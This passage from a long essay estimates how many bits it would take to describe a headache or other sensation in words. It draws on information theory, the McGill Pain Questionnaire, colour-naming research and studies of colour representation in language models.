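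The bound supports this reading less than it seems to. A person's long-term knowledge is part of the wiring that determines her distribution, and Mary knows, and could recite, everything physical about how other people respond to red. A program with access to her brain could therefore find almost everything it needed to reconstruct another person's distribution. It would also need instructions for reading her memory, but these could be far shorter than the facts stored there. So K(p_speaker|p_Mary) could be quite small, and the upper bound on the extra bits Mary needs would then be low, even though she had never seen red.

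Knowing how a brain responds is different from having a brain that responds that way, and this difference may well explain Mary's situation. But Kolmogorov complexity doesn't distinguish the two, because a program can use facts just as well as abilities. Lewis had made the point about abilities without this mathematics, and adding it doesn't strengthen the point.

### Finite by assumption

Ji and colleagues conclude that experiences are describable in principle, even to a listener who knows nothing about human brains. Such a listener would need a very long message, but K(s) is always finite. This conclusion follows from their assumptions that experience depends entirely on neural activity and that every quantity in the model has a limited number of digits. People who think qualia are nonphysical reject the first assumption, so the result gives them no reason to change their minds.

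Limiting the number of digits is a normal convenience in computer modelling, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that rounding loses information. But richness then depends on how finely one rounds. If the woman's headache is equally likely to throb at any rate between one and two beats a second, recording the rate to a tenth of a beat takes about 3.3 bits. Recording it to a hundredth takes about 6.6, and the figure grows without limit as the steps shrink. The model therefore shows at most that someone could describe her brain activity to any chosen precision. Such a description could specify her sensation to any chosen precision only if small changes in the activity made no more than small changes in how she feels.

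### Richness and noise

H(S) is also an odd measure of how rich a single experience is. Suppose one woman has eight kinds of elaborate headache, each with its own rhythm, shape and position, while another has a plain ache that comes in eight strengths. If each woman's eight headaches are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits for both, because it then depends only on the number of alternatives and not on how much detail each contains.

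Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single state, but it counts noise as content. If each of a million pixels on a television screen is randomly black or white, an exact record of the picture takes about a million bits. A viewer who reports only "static" leaves out nearly all of them, but couldn't have told this picture from the next one anyway. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* discusses a measure called sophistication, which avoids this problem by counting only the bits needed to describe the simplest set of which the data is a typical member. For the static, that set is all black-and-white pictures of that size, which takes very few bits to describe.

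In the model of Ji and colleagues, S is the experience itself, so neural noise that the woman doesn't feel shouldn't count towards what she fails to report. But anyone measuring the loss would have to start from recordings of her brain and find some way to separate the noise from what she feels.

Studies of meditation suggest that the entropy of brain activity, meaning how varied and unpredictable it is, can be a poor guide to how rich an experience is. Researchers have found raised entropy in people in deep meditative absorption, who stay awake and report experiences with almost no content. This doesn't fit a popular theory that richer experiences go with higher entropy. *The Complex Brain Hypothesis* (Mago, Lopez-Sola and colleagues, 2026) discusses the theory, which does fit sleep, ordinary waking and the vivid effects of LSD.

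Mago and colleagues illustrate their answer with cream poured into black coffee, an example they take from Scott Aaronson and others. The entropy rises steadily as the cream mixes in. A slightly blurred picture of the cup takes few bits to describe at first, when white sits above black, many while the cream forms swirls, and few again when everything is brown. They compare the experience of a person on LSD to the swirls, and the meditator's to the brown coffee. They propose that richness depends on how far sensory evidence moves the brain's beliefs away from what it expected, and say that testing this hypothesis will require better measures of complexity. But if the findings about meditation hold up, the entropy of someone's brain activity is a poor guide to how much she would have to say about her experience.

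### A one-bit name for a headache

Someone might object that any headache can have a very short description. We could add a rule to a general-purpose programming language that the program "0" prints a complete record of Tuesday's headache, and put a 1 in front of every existing program so that they all still work. In the new language, Tuesday's headache has a complexity of 1 bit, and the complexity of everything else rises by just 1 bit.

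The trick moves the record into the rules of the language. Ji and colleagues can reply that one should choose the language before choosing the headache, and that the listener doesn't have the record. They compare words with the arbitrary numbers that language models assign to them. The number for "cat" contains no information about the long list of values that represents the word inside the model. Similarly, a listener who hears only the headache's name would still need nearly all of K(s) to reconstruct the record. This is a good answer, and it preserves the difference between naming a sensation and describing it, but it also means that the figure for any one headache depends partly on the choice of language.

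### Messages and feelings

A more basic objection is that a listener can receive every bit and still not know what the headache is like. Information theorists never claimed otherwise. In *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, Weaver warns against confusing information with meaning, since a meaningful message and a nonsensical one can carry the same amount of information. If the woman's friend, who has never felt pain, hears "dull" over a clear telephone line, the line has transmitted the word without error.

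Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024), in *Shannon information and integrated information*, imagine two people linked so that whenever one thinks and says "gnat", the other hears and thinks "tang". If every thought were paired with a different one in this way, no information in Shannon's sense would be lost, but the two people would constantly misunderstand each other. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi also object that Kolmogorov complexity can give a symbol meaning only for an outside observer who supplies the program. Their own account, based on integrated information theory, is that the meaning of an experience is the way it feels, and that communicating it requires a similar structure of causes and effects in both brains. Readers who doubt that theory can still accept the "gnat" example.

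Ji and colleagues could reply that in their model *s* encodes the meaning of an experience, including its associations and its connection with what is happening around the person. A listener who reconstructed *s* in full would therefore have much more than a label. Ji and colleagues also claim only to explain why experience seems rich and hard to express, and accept that they may not have closed the gap between physical descriptions and what experience is like. Their measure can cover much of what people usually mean by understanding someone. But *s* is a list of numbers, which a computer could reconstruct without anybody feeling a throb.

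Le argues in *The Quantification Horizon Theory of Consciousness* that no list of numbers could do better. A number can be a name, as when someone decides to call deep blue 7 and light blue 31, though any other numbers would have done as well. It can also be a measurement, in which case the arithmetic reflects relations between things, such as one being twice as long as another or halfway between two others. Measurements can therefore show how one quality compares with others, but what a quality is like in itself can only be named, and a name conveys nothing about it.

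De Léon's remark about pineapples suggests the reply that a book about pain doesn't hurt, just as a book about fire doesn't burn. Le answers that we can say exactly how hot a fire is without making anyone feel heat, whereas with pain, the feeling is what we want to describe. This answer assumes that there is more to the feeling than its relations. Le openly treats that as a starting point, but structuralists deny it, and if they are right, a complete set of measurements would leave nothing out.

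Le also allows that a person's brain state might determine exactly which quality they experience, even if no description of that state could convey the quality. Brain states could then be numbered, with state 31 always producing the same exact throb. Writing "31" in the notes would identify the woman's headache exactly, but her friend couldn't learn from the number how it felt.

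## How precisely words can specify a sensation

The number 31 could identify the woman's headache only for someone who had the numbered list of brain states. Ordinary language needs no such list, and there is a simple argument that it can be as precise as anyone likes. A message of *n* bits can distinguish 2ⁿ alternatives, so 10 bits are enough for 1,024 headaches and 20 bits for about a million. English sentences have no maximum length, so however many headaches there are, some sentence is long enough to pick out one of them.

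If headaches vary continuously, the argument must include a tolerance, ε. Suppose a sensation can vary in *d* independent ways, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and a speaker wants to give its position on every scale to within ε.

1. She divides each scale into intervals of width 2ε. If she names the right interval and her listener takes its midpoint, he is at most ε away from the true value.
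2. Each scale has about 1/(2ε) intervals, so the *d* scales together have about (1/(2ε))ᵈ combinations.
3. Picking out one combination takes d·log₂(1/ε) − d bits. When ε is small, the first term is much the larger, so the cost is roughly d·log₂(1/ε).

With three dimensions and a tolerance of 0.01, each scale has 50 intervals, giving 125,000 combinations, which take 17 bits to specify (the rough formula gives 20). Halving the tolerance adds only 3 bits, one for each dimension. A speaker who chose freely from a list of 1,024 words would convey 10 bits with each word, so two words would be enough. Real sentences carry less information per word, because grammar and habit make many words predictable, but a short paragraph would be more than enough.

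Cantor's proof implies that finite sentences cannot name every point in a continuous space. They can still describe any point as precisely as required if the space has a finite number of dimensions. If headaches could differ in infinitely many independent ways, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1, even a rough description of one headache on every scale would never end.

The argument is sound, but it is about points in a space. It applies to headaches only if the speaker and listener agree on the dimensions and share anchors that fix what the numbers mean. The speaker must also be able to tell what values her own sensation has. To convey the headache as well as describe it, she needs a listener who can turn those values back into something he can feel or imagine.

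### Colour, taste and smell

Colour comes closest to meeting these conditions. In the notation devised by the painter Albert Munsell, 5R 4/14 stands for a vivid red: 5R is the hue, 4 the lightness and 14 the strength of the colour. The notation works because books of painted chips show the colour each code stands for. A decorator can hold chips against a wall until one matches, then send its code to a colleague, who can look up the same red in her own copy.

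Much of what the argument attributes to the speaker and the listener depends on the chips. The decorator compares two colours she can see, which people do far better than remembering colours, and her colleague gets the sensation from the paint. Without the book, few people could say whether a red was 4/14 or 4/12.

Specifying a colour doesn't take many bits. Scientists often give colours three coordinates in a space called CIELAB, in which equal distances are meant to look like equal differences in colour. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo note in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) that a distance of about 2.3 is just noticeable under controlled conditions. The colours in one of their collections span 98 units from dark to light, 184 from green to red and 202 from blue to yellow. A grid with steps of 2.3 over that range would have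 about 300,000 cells, so specifying one would take about 18 bits.

Taste has good reference points, because anyone can dissolve ten grams of sugar in a litre of water, but there is less agreement about its dimensions. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Taste*, many languages throughout history have had the categories sweet, bitter, salty and sour. Researchers still argue about whether to add others, such as the taste of fat, and some doubt that bitter is a single taste. What people usually call taste is flavour, which also includes odour, texture and temperature. *Basic Sensible Qualities and the Structure of Appearance* makes this distinction and argues that basic tastes might explain how tastes are related, but that a similar explanation fails for colours. A scheme for describing one sense may therefore not work for another, or for pain.

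Smell is even harder to specify in words. People have roughly 400 kinds of odour receptor, and nobody can sniff a cup of coffee and report a value for each. If each kind supplied a dimension with ten levels, specifying a smell would take about 1,300 bits, which is a long but possible message. People usually name a source instead, as in "it smells of coffee", which gives the listener a reference point but no scale.

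### Churchland's coordinates

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that sensations really are points in spaces like these. In a text that Leitl (1997) posted online as *Paul M. Churchland end (IV)*, Churchland treats a taste as four numbers, the levels of activity in the pathways from the sweet, sour, salty and bitter receptors. Similar tastes have similar numbers. If people can distinguish ten levels on each of the four axes, there are 10,000 tastes, and specifying one takes about 13 bits. Twenty facial features with five levels each could distinguish about 95 trillion faces.

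These figures are illustrations, not measurements, and the choice of axes is open to doubt. Churchland relied on the across-fibre pattern theory of taste, which dates from 1963. Erickson, a psychologist who has long promoted that theory, worries that scientists' words and techniques may distract them from how the nervous system represents things. If he is right, "sweet" and "sour" could be poor names for the actual axes.

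In *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States*, Churchland (1985) suggested that people could learn to describe their sensations in the terms of neuroscience. Like Dennett, he pointed to musicians and wine tasters, who learn to distinguish the parts of a sound or taste that once seemed simple. Similarly, someone who had mastered a completed neuroscience might look at a tomato and notice that a certain network in her brain was firing at 90 hertz.

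*The Introspectibility of Brain States as Such* (2006) explains what would count as noticing. Someone who sees steam rising from a cup and concludes that the coffee is hot has inferred the heat. If she puts a finger in the coffee and immediately thinks "hot", she has perceived it. For Churchland, the difference is how automatic the thought is, not how much theory it involves. By that standard she could learn to introspect "90 hertz", but an automatic thought can still be imprecise. If she simply learned to say "90 hertz" whenever she would have called a headache "dull", the new term would cover the same range of headaches. To be more precise, she would have to be able to tell 90 hertz from 91.

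Churchland also thought that coordinates might help someone imagine a sensation she had never had. A skilled musician who is told the name of an unfamiliar chord can imagine its sound, then pick it out from three or four chords. Colours may be like chords of three notes, since the eye has three types of cone. Mary might therefore be able to imagine red from its coordinates before seeing it.

The comparison is less encouraging than it looks, because the musician has already heard the notes in the chord and is doing what Lee called recombination. Mary has seen white, which stimulates all three types of cone together, but never a colour that stimulates them in very different proportions. She is more like someone who has heard a single chord all her life, sometimes loud and sometimes soft, and has to imagine each of its notes alone. Similarly, Dennett's guitarist could hear the overtone in the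 open string only after plucking it separately.

Churchland grants that his argument doesn't abolish the distinction between knowing something by description and knowing it by acquaintance. A friend who has never felt pain might have nothing to apply the headache's coordinates to, however precise they were. A listener who has had several headaches could use the same coordinates to adjust one he remembers, for example by imagining it slower and further back.

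### Colour words as compression

In ordinary speech, people are far less precise than they could be. Suppose a speaker has in mind one of 330 equally likely colour chips. Identifying it exactly would take 8.4 bits of information. If she has eleven colour words, each covering thirty chips, one word conveys about 3.5 bits and leaves 4.9 missing. A larger vocabulary would reduce the missing information, but people would have more words to learn and choose between.

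Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, measured how well languages handle this trade-off. They had names for the same 330 chips from speakers of 110 languages in non-industrial societies, and from speakers of American English. In their model, the speaker's meaning M is a small blur around one chip in CIELAB space, because people cannot confidently distinguish very similar colours. Y is a particular colour within the blur, and W is the word. The best naming system is the one that minimises

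I(M;W) − β·I(Y;W)

I(M;W) is the complexity of the vocabulary, the number of bits about the speaker's meaning that her word preserves. I(Y;W) is its accuracy, the number of bits about the colour that the listener gets from the word, and β is the weight given to accuracy. If β is 1 or less, the best system uses one word for everything and so conveys 0 bits. As β grows without limit, the best system gives every chip its own word.

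All the languages came close to the theoretical limit, falling short by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.70 under a rival measure that based complexity on the number of common colour words. Real languages also divided up the chips similarly to the ideal systems, even though the ideal systems differed only in β. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* replicates the result and adds that real languages cluster towards the simpler end of the range. *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* reports that even artificial neural networks develop efficient colour names when they have to communicate about colours.

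This suggests that colour words are coarse because having fewer words is worth the loss of accuracy. In the model, a community that cares more about accuracy could add words until each chip has one. But the model starts with colours that already have coordinates and samples, so it can't show that people could do the same for a sensation that has neither.

An efficient vocabulary also doesn't guarantee that two speakers use it alike. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* reports that Hadza speakers in Tanzania named, on average, only about half of 23 coloured tiles, and that a typical tile received about eight different names across all the speakers. Witzel (2016), in *New Insights Into the Evolution of Color Terms*, points out that some tiles were more vivid than others, which may account for some of the results. Still, two Hadza speakers looking at the same tile could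 not count on choosing the same word for it.

People make up for coarse words by relying on context. In a game designed by Monroe and colleagues, a speaker and a listener see the same three colours, and the speaker describes one of them so that the listener can click on it. "Darkish red" may be enough. Using 38,975 successful rounds, Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, calculated that someone who had only the words could get within 0.2 of the colour, on their scale of distance, at most 70 per cent of the time. This limit applies to any reader or computer program, however much text it has learned from, because the missing information was in the other two colours on the screen.

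That is an upper limit on how much those speakers said, not on how much they could have said. Choosing among three colours takes at most 1.6 bits of information, and a speaker had no reason to say more once her partner could choose. With 300 similar reds on the screen, she would have needed a longer description. The woman can be just as brief at home, where her husband may learn more from "it's the Tuesday one again" than a new doctor would from a paragraph.

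### Describing soap and rock

*Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* (Liao, Sawayama and Xiao, 2024) reports a harder test of verbal description. The researchers generated 72 pictures of soaps, rocks, squishy toys and materials halfway between two of these. Sixteen people arranged the pictures on a screen so that similar materials lay close together. They also described each picture, giving the material's name, colour, optical properties, mechanical properties and surface texture. The researchers used a language model to convert the descriptions into lists of numbers so that they could measure how similar any two descriptions were.

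For the group as a whole, similarities between the descriptions correlated at 0.74 with similarities between the pictures. Both sets of similarities gave three clusters, one like soap, one like rock and one like squishy toys. Liao and colleagues also tried to pair each picture with its own description from the similarities alone, using the label-free matching method from the colour studies. The method paired 9 of the 72 correctly. With one person's data at a time, it got between 1 and 5 right, where chance would give 1. It mostly confused pictures of the same general kind, and did worst with the in-between materials. The material's name carried much of the information, and without it the group correlation fell to 0.50.

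Liao and colleagues conclude that the descriptions missed fine visual differences. The matching rate alone is weak evidence for this, because OpenCLIP, a program that worked from the pictures themselves, matched only 11 of the 72 to people's arrangements, so even perfect descriptions might have done little better. More convincingly, adding OpenCLIP's data about the pictures to a person's own descriptions improved the researchers' predictions of that person's arrangement, for all sixteen people. Something visible had influenced their judgements but was missing from their words, or at least from the language model's version of them.

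However, the participants weren't trying to describe the pictures as precisely as language allows. Each used between 37 and 288 different words for the whole set, and nobody had asked them to keep writing until a reader could find the right picture. They would have had a reason to say more if a partner had kept choosing the wrong one.

Participants agreed more closely in how they described the pictures (average correlation 0.57) than in how they arranged them (0.41). Two patients who both call their pain throbbing may likewise have less similar sensations than the shared word suggests. Averaging across people can hide such differences. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025), people arranged either 100 photographs of scenes or captions describing them. The averaged arrangements correlated at 0.78, but the correlation between individuals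 was only 0.16. Some of that gap is ordinary error, which averaging removes, but the higher figure still describes the group rather than any particular speaker.

### What language models learn about colour

Language models learn largely from text, so testing them is another way to find out how much words convey about the structure of sensation. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023) asked two of OpenAI's models to rate the similarity of the 93 colours that people had rated. The models received each colour as a hex code, six characters that give the amounts of red, green and blue. The researchers also calculated the distances between the colours in two standard colour spaces, RGB and CIELAB. The table compares each set of ratings or distances with the average ratings of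 people with typical colour vision.

| Compared with people | Correlation | Colours matched without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| CIELAB distances | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| RGB distances | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Chance | – | 1.1% |

GPT-4 evidently did more than compute distances from the codes. Its matching rate was higher than the 51 per cent for two groups of people, probably in part because the researchers compared it with the average of all the participants instead of the average of a smaller group. But OpenAI developed GPT-4 to take images as input, so its advantage over GPT-3.5 may not come from text.

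Both models are now several generations old, and much of the newer research examines the internal states of smaller models that are open to inspection. Loyola and colleagues gave colour descriptions to five text-only models and one that also handles images. At each layer, they compared the similarities between the model's internal states for different descriptions with the distances between the colours in CIELAB, using a score on which 1 means the same pattern. With samples of 122 English descriptions, the text-only models' scores peaked at 0.20 to 0.26, usually in the earliest layers, and fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the last. Descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", had peak scores three to four times higher than ones like "dull teal". Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models have learned how languages name colours and not how colours look.

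The models' scores for overall resemblance to CIELAB probably understate how much usable colour information the models contain. CIELAB only approximates human judgement, and Kawakita and colleagues could match hardly any of its colours with people's. A simple classifier using one model's sixth layer could also tell warm colours from cool ones 96.7 per cent of the time.

Results for other senses are mixed. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (2026) reports human-like patterns for colour, emotion, pitch and taste inside language models. The emotion pattern lasted into the later layers, but the taste pattern appeared early and quickly broke down. When Qihui Xu and colleagues had text-only models rate words, the ratings were closest to people's on features unrelated to the senses or movement. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) discusses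 that result and cautions that finding weak sensory representations doesn't rule out better ones.

Training on pictures helps, but it doesn't guarantee humanlike colour judgements. In *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026), Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compared sixteen networks with people's colour ratings. The closest was CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that models that handle both images and text name typical colours much as people do but differ on less typical ones, and may give the same colour different names on different objects. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) tested 162 models on 100 words that people associate with colours. Many made considerably larger errors than people did, and more training data alone did not fix this. None of these studies repeats the 93-colour test on the best current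 chat models, which may do much better.

Text can carry so much of the structure of sensations because people constantly write about which ones are alike. A model can learn from people's words that orange is closer to red than to blue, as Marmor's blind students did. But giving the right similarity ratings is poor evidence of feeling. The CIELAB formula correlates with people's ratings almost as well as GPT-4 does, and nobody thinks a formula sees colours. Shepard and Cooper's rod monochromat also gave roughly normal rankings without seeing colours.

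A structuralist could reply that a system with all the relations of human colour experience would thereby have the experience. Ratings of 93 colour codes test only a few of those relations, and leave out, for example, how colours relate to sounds and pains. A poor match wouldn't show that a model feels nothing, either. Colour-blind people have experiences, yet their ratings matched GPT-4's no better than chance.

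## How many bits a headache would take

People can specify a colour with painted chips and agreed coordinates, but headaches have neither. Virginia Woolf thought that English hardly had words for them. In *On Being Ill* (1926), she wrote that a schoolgirl in love can borrow from Shakespeare or Keats, but that when someone tries to describe a pain in the head to a doctor, "language at once runs dry". In her account, the sufferer has to coin a word by crushing the pain and a lump of sound together, which is roughly what Wittgenstein's diarist tries to do with "S".

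In *The Body in Pain* (1985), the literary scholar Elaine Scarry made the stronger claim that physical pain destroys language and returns people to the cries they made before they learned to speak. Much of her book is about torture, and someone who is screaming isn't describing anything. But the woman with the headache can talk the whole time, so Scarry's argument doesn't explain any trouble she has describing it.

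The historian Joanna Bourke disagreed with Scarry in *The Story of Pain* (2014), which draws on three centuries of letters, memoirs and medical writing. She found that people in pain talked about it a great deal, often in metaphors, as they still do. In the South China Morning Post's *What is a cluster headache?*, a man compares his attacks to having a white-hot screwdriver pushed through his eyeball and wired to a rising electric current. The psychologist Larry Schor told The Hospitalist that "headache" was a terrible word for this condition because the pain doesn't ache, and described it as "piercing" instead.

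A shortage of English words for pain might be due more to English than to pain itself. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, review a study that ranked the senses by how easily speakers of each of 20 languages could name what they perceived. The researchers found 13 different rankings, with smell usually last. Yet speakers of Jahai, a language of hunter-gatherers in Malaysia, have about a dozen abstract words for smells and name smells as consistently as colours.

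Bourke's evidence refutes Woolf if Woolf meant that people have nothing to say about pain, but it doesn't show that their descriptions are precise. Hardly any readers have had a screwdriver through the eye, so they must combine pains they know to imagine that one. Two people with quite different headaches might also choose the same image.

Doctors nevertheless diagnose most headaches from what patients tell them. *Der Cluster Headache Impact Questionnaire* (Kamm, Straube and Ruscheweyh, 2025) describes cluster headache as very severe attacks, strictly on one side, around the eye or temple. They last from 15 minutes to three hours, and the eye waters or the nose runs on the same side. The woman's pain is in the right place, but it goes on all afternoon and her eye is dry, so her doctor will probably suspect migraine. The doctor needs very little information to get that far, since choosing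 among sixteen equally likely diagnoses takes only 4 bits. Much of that information is about timing and tears rather than how the pain feels.

### The McGill Pain Questionnaire

The best-known attempt to give patients more words for pain began when the psychologists Ronald Melzack and Warren Torgerson collected 102 of them from medical writing and asked people to sort them. In *On the Language of Pain* (1971), they reported that English has many such words and that people largely agree on which belong together. Melzack turned the results into a form, and in *The McGill Pain Questionnaire* (1975) he explained how to convert the answers into numbers that researchers could analyze statistically.

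Melzack's one-page *McGill Pain Questionnaire* (1970) lists 78 words in 20 groups. Ten groups describe sensations ("hot, burning, scalding, searing"), five describe emotion or bodily distress ("fearful, frightful, terrifying"), one gives an overall judgement, and four are miscellaneous. As *Pain-QuILT* explains, patients choose the best word from each group, or none if nothing fits. *How is pain associated with pelvic mesh implants measured?* adds that each group runs from mild to intense. In one group, "jumping" scores 1, "flashing" 2 and "shooting" 3, and the scores from all the groups are added up to rate the pain.

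This scoring could misrepresent the woman's pain. "Dull" ranks lowest in its group, below "sore", "hurting", "aching" and "heavy". If she chose "heavy" last month and "dull" on Tuesday, her score would fall by 4, as if the pain were milder, although she may have meant only that it was less sharp.

The groups contain 6, 3, 5, 3, 5, 3, 4, 4, 5, 4, 2, 2, 3, 5, 2, 5, 4, 5, 3 and 5 words. Each group allows one more answer than it has words, because "none" is also an answer. Multiplying the numbers of answers gives about 34 trillion possible combinations, or 44.9 bits.

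A completed form would carry that much information only if every combination were equally likely. Suppose patients choose one word from each of two groups of four, and each word is chosen equally often. If the choices are independent, the two answers carry 4 bits. If patients always choose words of matching severity, the second answer adds nothing and the total is 2 bits. Real answers fall somewhere in between.

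Boyle, Fernández and Ortet (2003), in *El cuestionario de dolor de McGill (McGill Pain Questionnaire -MPQ)*, review evidence that the overlap is large. Holroyd and colleagues analysed the answers of about 2,000 people with chronic pain and explained the patterns with three factors. Two-thirds of the variation that these factors explained was common to all three. Other researchers found that most patients choose only a minority of the words, and that some don't understand "lancinating" or "rasping". Melzack had answered an earlier criticism of this kind by arguing that many attributes go together but are easy to tell apart, as colour and texture are. He was right that correlated answers can describe different things, but a listener who has heard one answer learns less from the other than if the two were unrelated.

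A later short version has 22 items, each rated from 0 to 10, which allows 76 bits of answers, far more than the longer form. Patients who rate one item highly tend to rate related items highly too, so the larger number doesn't mean that the short version describes pain more fully.

Patients also change their answers. Boyle and colleagues cite a study in which people with cancer filled in the form several times, and their choice of groups was consistent 66 to 80 per cent of the time. Suppose a given group is as likely to apply as not, and each answer is independently right 85 per cent of the time. Two answers will then agree about 75 per cent of the time, and each will carry about 0.4 bits instead of 1. But if the patients' pain changed between sessions, some of the inconsistency was accurate reporting.

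The form tracks the strength of a pain better than it identifies the cause. Boyle and colleagues report that scores respond to painkillers and recovery, and that patients with acute and chronic pain show somewhat different patterns. But the words don't distinguish well between back pain, headache and arthritis. The short form did a little better. Patients with leg ulcers caused by bad veins often chose "throbbing", "burning" and "itchy", while those whose ulcers came from blocked arteries chose "sharp" and "hurting". Poor diagnosis is weak evidence of poor description, because two patients with the same disease may have different pains, and a form that captured the difference perfectly would make their diagnosis look less certain.

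### An estimate for one headache

One can also list the ways a headache might vary and count the steps each needs, rather than counting the answers on a form. In the 1940s James Hardy, Harold Wolff and Helen Goodell measured the steps in strength by heating patches of skin with a lamp. They counted about 21 noticeable steps between the faintest pain and the point where more heat no longer hurt more, which gives 4.4 bits. Such counts depend on the procedure, and heat pain on the skin differs from a migraine. But the exact number hardly matters here, since ten steps would take 3.3 bits and a hundred would take 6.6.

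The other rows of the table are round figures for illustration. A head has a volume of roughly four litres, so dividing it into two-centimetre cubes gives 500 possible locations for the centre of the pain.

| Feature | Assumption | Possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | Noticeable steps | 21 | 4.4 |
| Quality | Five qualities, such as sharpness and heat, at four levels each | 1,024 | 10.0 |
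| Location | Centre of the pain, to the nearest two-centimetre cube | 500 | 9.0 |
| Extent | Eight sizes | 8 | 3.0 |
| Rate of throbbing | 0.5 to 2.5 a second, in steps of 0.1 | 20 | 4.3 |
| Depth of throbbing | Four levels | 4 | 2.0 |
| Total | | 6.9 billion | 32.7 |

About 33 bits would therefore pick out the woman's headache from nearly seven billion others. Headaches would take fewer bits on average if some combinations were much more common than others, for example because strong headaches throb more deeply.

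Errors that make the total too low may be larger, because the table includes only features that somebody has thought of. It leaves out how unpleasant the pain is, which can differ from how strong it is. But each extra feature with ten levels adds only 3.3 bits, so ten forgotten ones would only double the total. Omitting variation within the painful area matters more. If the pain filled ten of the two-centimetre cubes and had its own strength and quality in each, the rows for strength and quality would take 144 bits instead of 14.

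Greater precision would add little to the total. The table uses twelve scales (one each for strength, size, rate and depth, three for position and five for quality), so halving every step adds twelve bits and brings the total to 45. Making every step a hundred times smaller would bring it to only about 112 bits. Most of that extra precision would be wasted, since the woman couldn't tell whether the finer figures were right.

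Time makes much more difference. If the headache lasts four hours and she repeats the whole description every minute, the record takes about 7,800 bits. Repeating it every second takes 470,000, and ten times a second takes 4.7 million. But most of those entries would be the same as the ones before. If only the strength changed, and each minute it was equally likely to stay the same, rise one step or fall one step, recording the changes would take 380 bits. Adding the original description brings the total to 413. If the throb were regular, she wouldn't need to record each beat either, because its rate and depth are already in the table.

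The estimate therefore ranges from about 30 bits to several million, and most of that range comes from how often she reports and how much she repeats. None of these figures is the entropy of her sensation, which depends on what she could feel and how likely each possible headache is. If the throb has a quality that none of the rows covers, the calculation can't estimate how many bits that quality would need.

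### A colour, a smell and a whole moment

A colour takes about 18 bits by the same kind of counting. The headache takes more because it has a position, a size and a rhythm as well as a quality. A coloured light flashing somewhere in a room would be a fairer comparison.

Estimates of the information in a smell range from 13.3 bits to about 1,300. Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2014), in *Is Consciousness Computable?*, assume that people can distinguish 10,000 smells, so identifying one yields 13.3 bits. They contrast this with a detector in a candle factory that only has to separate chocolate from lavender, and so yields 1 bit when it identifies chocolate. Knight (2025), in *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer*, allows 40 bits, based on a study that put the number of distinguishable smells at a trillion or more. The neuroscientist Markus Meister has argued that the study's total rests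 on a mistake in the calculation. The 1,300 bits calculated earlier, from ten levels for each of 400 kinds of receptor, measure the states the receptors might be in rather than the smells people can tell apart.

Knight's main aim is to count the bits in everything a person senses at one moment. He reaches about 200,000:

- Vision gets 25,000 bits. He starts with a frame of high-definition video, which takes nearly 50 million bits, applies the compression that video companies use, and then divides by about ten to allow for further limits of perception.
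- Hearing gets 320 bits, and smell and taste get 40 each.
- Touch gets 150,000. He divides the skin into 15,000 patches and allows each one 10 bits for pressure, temperature, pain and pleasure.

These figures add up to 175,400, so Knight rounded up to get his final total, even though he calls it conservative. Most of the total comes from touch, for which he assumes no compression. But a shirt presses on thousands of patches of skin in much the same way, so a short description could cover them together. If touch were as compressible as video, its share would shrink to a small fraction of the total.

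By Knight's figure, the 33-bit headache would be about one six-thousandth of what the woman senses at that moment, though she would probably say it was most of what she noticed. Both can be true because bits measure the number of possible alternatives, not how much a sensation matters to the person who feels it.

Knight also argues that a moment of experience requires a record of all the moments before it. His example is that red wine tastes different to someone who has been drinking red than to someone who expected white. He concludes that after *n* moments, a description needs *n* × 200,000 bits, which soon exceeds what a brain could store. The example is good, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The amount of water in a bath depends on every moment since someone turned on the tap, yet a single number describes it. Similarly, last month's headache may partly determine how Tuesday's throb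 feels, but a description of Tuesday's throb could include that effect without including the earlier headache.

### How long it would take to say

Christophe Coupé and his colleagues measured the rate of speech in 17 languages in 2019. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a syllable carries 5 to 8 bits, depending on the language. People speak more syllables per second in languages whose syllables carry less, so speech in each language carries about 39 bits a second.

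Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, calculate a much lower rate for someone listening to English. A comfortable speaking pace is 160 words a minute. They count five characters to a word but only one bit to a character, because a person who has followed the text so far can usually guess the next letter. That comes to 13 bits a second. Coupé and his colleagues predicted each syllable only from the one before it, which leaves more to guess. The lower figure is probably more accurate for an attentive listener.

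Zheng and Meister also estimate that people read at 28 to 45 bits a second, far below the 190 that Fernando and colleagues used. At these slower speeds, a reader would need between 60 and 100 hours, instead of fifteen, to read one second of optic-nerve signals.

"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" puts the information rate of human behaviour as a whole at 10 bits a second. A good typist produces ten characters a second, at one bit each. A champion who solved a Rubik's cube blindfolded studied it for 5.5 seconds first. It takes 65 bits to specify one of the cube's possible arrangements, so he took in about 12 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in 18 bits a second. The senses take in something like a billion bits a second.

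The table applies the two rates, 39 and 10 bits a second, to some of the totals above.

| What the speaker describes | Bits | At 39 bits a second | At 10 bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The headache once | 33 | 0.8 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| The same, with every step halved | 45 | 1.1 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| Once, then changes in strength each minute for four hours | 413 | 11 seconds | 41 seconds |
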